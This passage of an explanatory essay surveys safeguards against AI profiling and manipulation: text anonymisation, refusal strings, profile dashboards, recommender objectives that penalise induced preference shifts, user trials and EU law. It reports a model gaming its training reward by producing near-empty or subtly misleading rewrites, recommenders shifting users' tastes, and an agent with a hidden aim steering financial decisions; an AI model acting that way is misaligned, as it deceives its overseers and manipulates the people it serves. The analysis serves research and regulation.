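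This version of the method has an awkward flaw, which is that users must send their private text to the company that runs GPT-4. Staab and colleagues also tested models that people can run themselves, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the procedure can ruin a text when the model is small. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters specifically for this job. During training, it wrote eight versions of each text, and a fixed copy of the model scored them:

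score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness

Privacy depends on how many attributes a copy of the model still guesses with confidence from the rewritten text, and how confident it is. A rewrite scores −1 if its usefulness is below 0.55, or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original. Without the length limit, the model learned to produce almost empty texts, which reveal nothing. When the researchers penalised only correct guesses, it learned to reword clues just enough to mislead its copy, and a stronger attacker could still recover them.

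The table shows results for 723 synthetic comments. A more capable model, GLM-5, was both the attacker and the judge of how much meaning survived.

| Version of the text | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning preserved (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Masked by Microsoft's tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
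| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

Every step towards privacy removes some meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) reports the same trade-off at five levels of strictness with several commercial models. Losing more than half of the meaning might be acceptable in a forum joke, but not in a question to a doctor.

The protection also varies by attribute. In the most private version, the attacker's accuracy fell from 76% to 30% for age, but only from 56% to 54% for income. The attributes in both studies were facts such as age, occupation and place of birth. Neither tested whether rewriting hides personality, which may show more in the overall tone of a text than in any single clue.

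Rewriting doesn't help with behaviour other than writing. A chess player, for example, would have to play differently. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that a player's games with different first moves looked as different from each other as they did from other people's games, so someone with two accounts could make them harder to link by using different openings on each. But few people would change what they buy or how they treat a business partner just to make a model less accurate.

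### Refusing to infer

Another approach leaves the clues in the text and tries to stop the model from using them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) combines rewriting with a string of characters that makes a language model refuse to infer anything about the writer. On open models, the combination reduced the attacker's accuracy from about 50% to below 5%. The method for finding the string doesn't work on closed models, where only the rewriting helps. An attacker who noticed the string could presumably delete it.

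Developers could make their models refuse to infer a writer's traits, which would require nothing from the writer. *DAIQ* (2025) tested 18 models on questions that contain no information about the person asking. The models often inferred the person's demographics anyway, usually assuming that they belonged to a socially dominant group, and these assumptions influenced the answers. The models guessed much less often when they were told to abstain if they had no evidence.

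That could help a company that wants to treat its users fairly, but it would do less against someone determined to profile people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop their method of identifying anonymous writers, because it consists of summarising posts, searching, and ranking the results, and each step looks harmless.

A refusal also only stops the model from stating a guess about the user. Its answers can still depend on an internal setting for the user's status that it never mentions, as in the example of flights to Hawaii. A chatbot could therefore decline to guess someone's income and still offer them worse options because of it.

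### Showing users their profile

A chatbot could show users what it has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard beside the conversation that displays the chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0% to 100%. All four start as "unknown" and change as the conversation continues. Users can correct an estimate by pinning it, for example by setting "male" to 100%. The dashboard then changes the model's activations as described earlier, and users see an alert when this has changed the answer.

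If a dashboard shows users how the chatbot has classified them, someone who sees worse offers after being marked as poor could notice the connection and change the label. But the dashboard is only as accurate as its probes, and it shows only the attributes that the developer chose to look for. If it shows a user's education but not their weakness for flattery, it could give them false reassurance.

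The learner models used for steering would be even harder to display, because users could not recognise themselves in a list of unnamed numbers or correct a mistake in it. If users do correct their profiles, the operator gets more accurate data about them, which is good for users if the operator is honest but would also help a manipulator.

Little research has examined what people want. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), earlier studies showed that models can infer personal information and that this can be both useful and a threat to privacy, but they did not show how users judge such inferences.

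### Changing what the system is rewarded for

The safeguards above try to limit the information a system has about people. Another option is to let it have a lot of information but remove any incentive for it to change people. Removing the incentive matters most for systems that plan ahead. A recommender, which chooses the posts or videos someone sees next, can get more clicks in the long run by making its users' tastes easier to satisfy.

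Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe both a user's preferences, u, and an item, x, as lists of numbers. The value of the item to the user is u·x, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary recommender tries to maximise this value for the preferences the user has at the time, even if the recommender itself created them. The researchers add two terms:

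score = u(now)·x + ν₁·u(start)·x + ν₂·u(natural)·x

The first term is the item's value to the person as they are now. The second is its value to the person as they were at the start, and the third is its value to the person they would have become if the recommendations had been random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose Maya initially values cooking videos at 3 and angry political videos at 1. A recommender could raise her value for angry videos to 5, or it could stick to cooking and raise her value for that to 4. If it showed her random videos instead, she would value cooking at 3 and angry videos at 2. Judged only by the preferences she would have when watching, angry videos score higher, at 5 against 4 for cooking. If her initial preferences and her preferences after random videos are each added with a weight of 1, cooking scores higher, at 10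 (4 + 3 + 3) against 8 (5 + 1 + 2) for angry videos.

To use this score, the developer has to estimate preferences that nobody can observe, including those Maya would have had with a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues train a network on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender before anyone deploys it. Dezfouli and colleagues used a similar learner model to train their adversaries, whereas Carroll and colleagues use theirs to protect people.

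The researchers tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the total value of the recommended items, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the two added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

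The recommender that planned ahead did best by the usual standard, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by the users' original preferences. The added terms largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to consider slight.

These figures come from training and testing with the true rules of the simulation. Using only what it had learned, the network still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the harmful one's total score at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the safer one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. An audit based on such a network could therefore underestimate the harm done by the recommender it is meant to detect.

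### Giving no credit for changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing a system's reward for changing "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, rather than penalising the change. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify what we want for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do damage.

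A recommender can get a click by showing an article the user already likes, or by first changing the user's tastes. In the second case, a causal path runs from the recommender's action through the user's tastes (the delicate state) to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines a system as having an incentive along such a path if, were it able to choose its effect on the user's tastes separately from all its other effects, that choice would make a difference to its reward.

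To block the path, Farquhar and colleagues calculate the reward for an action a as if the delicate state had developed in some default way. Slightly simplified, the system maximises

expected reward(a, Z_ā)

Here ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the state the user's tastes would have been in after that action. The recommender is still rewarded for finding articles that suit those tastes, but no longer for changing the user's tastes.

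In one example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. A robot trained with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path, and the objective gives it no incentive to rescue them.

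In a simulation of news recommendations, the new objective slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning a system that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions. Such stability seems less likely in someone who spends every evening with the same companion app.

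### Which changes count as legitimate?

Both methods need a baseline, a description of how the person would have developed without improper influence. The simplest baseline is the person as they were at the start, but this makes a recommender that introduces someone to jazz look as suspicious as one that gets them addicted to gambling. An app that helps someone stop gambling looks suspicious too.

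Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with what they would become if they had access to all content and enough time and ability to consider it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as the baseline. But a random feed isn't neutral. If 70% of uploads are angry, 70% of the feed will be too, and the "natural" user in the comparison becomes angrier. Farquhar and colleagues would prefer to compare users with what they would become under a trusted system, but somebody has to decide which system to trust.

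The problem is worse for chatbots because people often use them to change their own beliefs. A chatbot tutor that got no credit for changing a student's beliefs would have no incentive to teach. The developer would have to separate the beliefs the student asked to change from those the tutor should leave alone, and people's requests are rarely that precise. Neither method has been tested with real users, and companies that depend on engagement for income have little reason to run such a test.

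### Testing systems on people

A developer can test for manipulation by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or to a neutral version of it, then comparing their beliefs and decisions. This is more direct than scanning the chatbot's messages for manipulative language. In the PUPPET conversations, scores from such scans barely predicted how much users' beliefs changed.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

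n = 15.7 × σ²/d²

participants, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. With σ = 20, detecting a 10-point effect takes 63 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.43 points, which is what personal information added in the British experiments on political persuasion, takes about 34,000. A small trial can therefore rule out dramatic manipulation by a new chatbot, but not a small effect that adds up over millions of users.

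Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If a chatbot exploits only the 2% of users who are easiest to influence, a trial with 500 people in each group will have about ten such users in the chatbot group. Even if the chatbot moves each of them by 30 points, the average effect is 0.6 points, which the trial would almost certainly miss. To detect it, testers would have to recruit vulnerable people on purpose, which raises ethical problems.

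George and colleagues propose to detect manipulation from records of people's behaviour. An auditor would fit a network of four numbers to each user's choices and rewards, then work out where the network settles if the same event keeps happening, such as the user choosing one option and getting no reward. This resting point was −0.24 in data from ordinary play and 1.11 in data from people facing an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing one of the two options, as their units suggest, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. The auditor would flag users whose resting point lies outside the normal range.

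In a companion abstract, George and colleagues report that the resting points for rewarded choices in this task did not change significantly. The adversary apparently changed how people responded to missing a reward, but not how they responded to receiving one. That would fit its strategy of giving few rewards once a preference had formed.

These are early, unreplicated results from two laboratory tasks, and the abstracts report no false-alarm rate. The audit needs data from people who have not been manipulated, which may be hard to find if everybody uses the same version of a platform. A resting point can also move for reasons other than manipulation, such as a game getting better. In the laboratory, both options offered the same number of rewards, so a strong preference for one was suspicious. Auditors of a real platform would rarely know whether the options were equally rewarding. The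 platform also holds the records, so auditors need its cooperation or a law that compels it. Since the same measurements predicted who would be easy to steer, a manipulator could also use them to choose targets.

### Developers' own rules

The largest AI developers have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this would be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

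The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the risks to measure before each release, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in this category. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as banning the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating influence operations.

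OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if the framework is meant only for catastrophes, since an AI that persuades somewhat better than a skilled human is a less obvious catastrophe than one that helps build a biological weapon. But rules about what customers may do don't cover what a model learns in training. The flattering version of GPT-4o appeared in the same month, and no customer had to break a rule for it to affect people. OpenAI later said it would treat such behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

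Google DeepMind's threshold might not cover that case either, because it concerns severe harm from misuse. Both policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them, as OpenAI did.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and that substantially distort the person's behaviour. Both bans apply only if the result is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, but they apply even if nobody intended the system's effect.

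The first ban could cover the agent that Sabour and colleagues gave a hidden aim if someone used it to sell worthless investments to real customers. It probably would not cover a campaign that picks the most convincing of ten true arguments for each reader, since the readers can still make an informed decision. The second ban might apply to a lender who targets people in severe debt. It may not protect someone who is lonely or has low self-esteem, because neither is on the list.

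The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, are not binding but set out its interpretation of the law. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and whether it builds up over time. A system can also break the rules if it learned manipulative techniques in training, for example because users rated them highly. The chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned in this way to exploit a susceptible minority of users.

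The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No fine under either ban appears to be public yet.

Proving a case may be hard, because the legal test depends on what a person would otherwise have decided. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, the agent's hidden aim roughly doubled the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option. If it never steered anyone away from a harmful option, it caused 43% or 54% of those shifts, depending on which version of the article's figures is correct. There is good evidence that the agent manipulated people, but there is also a roughly 50% chance that any particular victim would have made the same mistake anyway.

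The AI Act also has rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers of the most capable models can comply, and it names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. The code's description of this risk includes personalised targeting of large populations, especially over long conversations in which people can't detect the influence. OpenAI and Google signed the code, so OpenAI has committed to assessing manipulation in Europe, although it removed that risk from its own list. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

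### Profiling and inferred data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies earlier, to the inference itself. It covers a profile even if no name is attached. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* explains that a unique identifier, such as a number in a tracking cookie, lets a company single out one person and follow their behaviour, so the data usually count as personal. The paper appeared online in 2025 but dates from when the GDPR was still a proposal.

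People have the right to see the data a company holds about them, to correct mistakes and to stop any profiling for direct marketing. They can also object to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A chatbot's choice of which argument to use on someone would rarely count as such a decision.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that information that indirectly reveals such facts can also count as sensitive. Anyone using a model to infer a person's religion from their YouTube searches would therefore need a special justification, usually explicit consent. But the list does not include personality, risk aversion or a tendency to trust strangers, although these may be more useful to a manipulator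 than religion.

Data-protection authorities have a longer record of enforcement. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka, the developer of the companion app Replika, €5 million because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no effective way to keep children out. The authority didn't have to prove that the app had manipulated its users, which is one reason data-protection law may be easier to enforce than the bans in the AI Act.

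### Do the rules go too far, or not far enough?

Critics can argue that the bans add legal risk for useful products and prevent little that wasn't already illegal. On this view, terms such as "purposefully manipulative" are too vague for a law with such high fines. A company that builds an app to help people quit smoking has to influence its users at weak moments, and might give up on personalised messages altogether if it couldn't tell what the law allowed. European consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not the seller uses AI. The evidence that personal data make persuasion much stronger is weak.

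The requirement of significant harm answers part of this objection, and the law's preamble exempts ordinary advertising and medical treatment that comply with other laws. These limits make the risk to developers smaller than the headline fines suggest, though a small company may not be able to afford the legal advice to confirm this.

The same requirement is the main reason to think the bans are too narrow. Suppose an app uses a learned model of its users to make 10 million people each spend €3 a month more than they want to. Each person loses €36 a year, which few courts would call significant, but together they lose €360 million. Similarly, a chatbot that changes one vote in a hundred could decide a close election without significantly harming any voter.

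Article 5(1)(a) includes significant harm to a group of persons, so a regulator could try to add up small losses across many people, and the guidelines allow it to consider the scale of the harm. Article 5(1)(b), however, mentions only harm to a person. An app that exploits the vulnerabilities of many poor or elderly users and takes a little from each could therefore be harder to prosecute under the ban meant to protect them.

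Another European law, the Digital Services Act, is better suited to small harms. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through addictive design, including endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission didn't have to show that any one user had suffered significant harm. But these duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover a companion app with a few million users.
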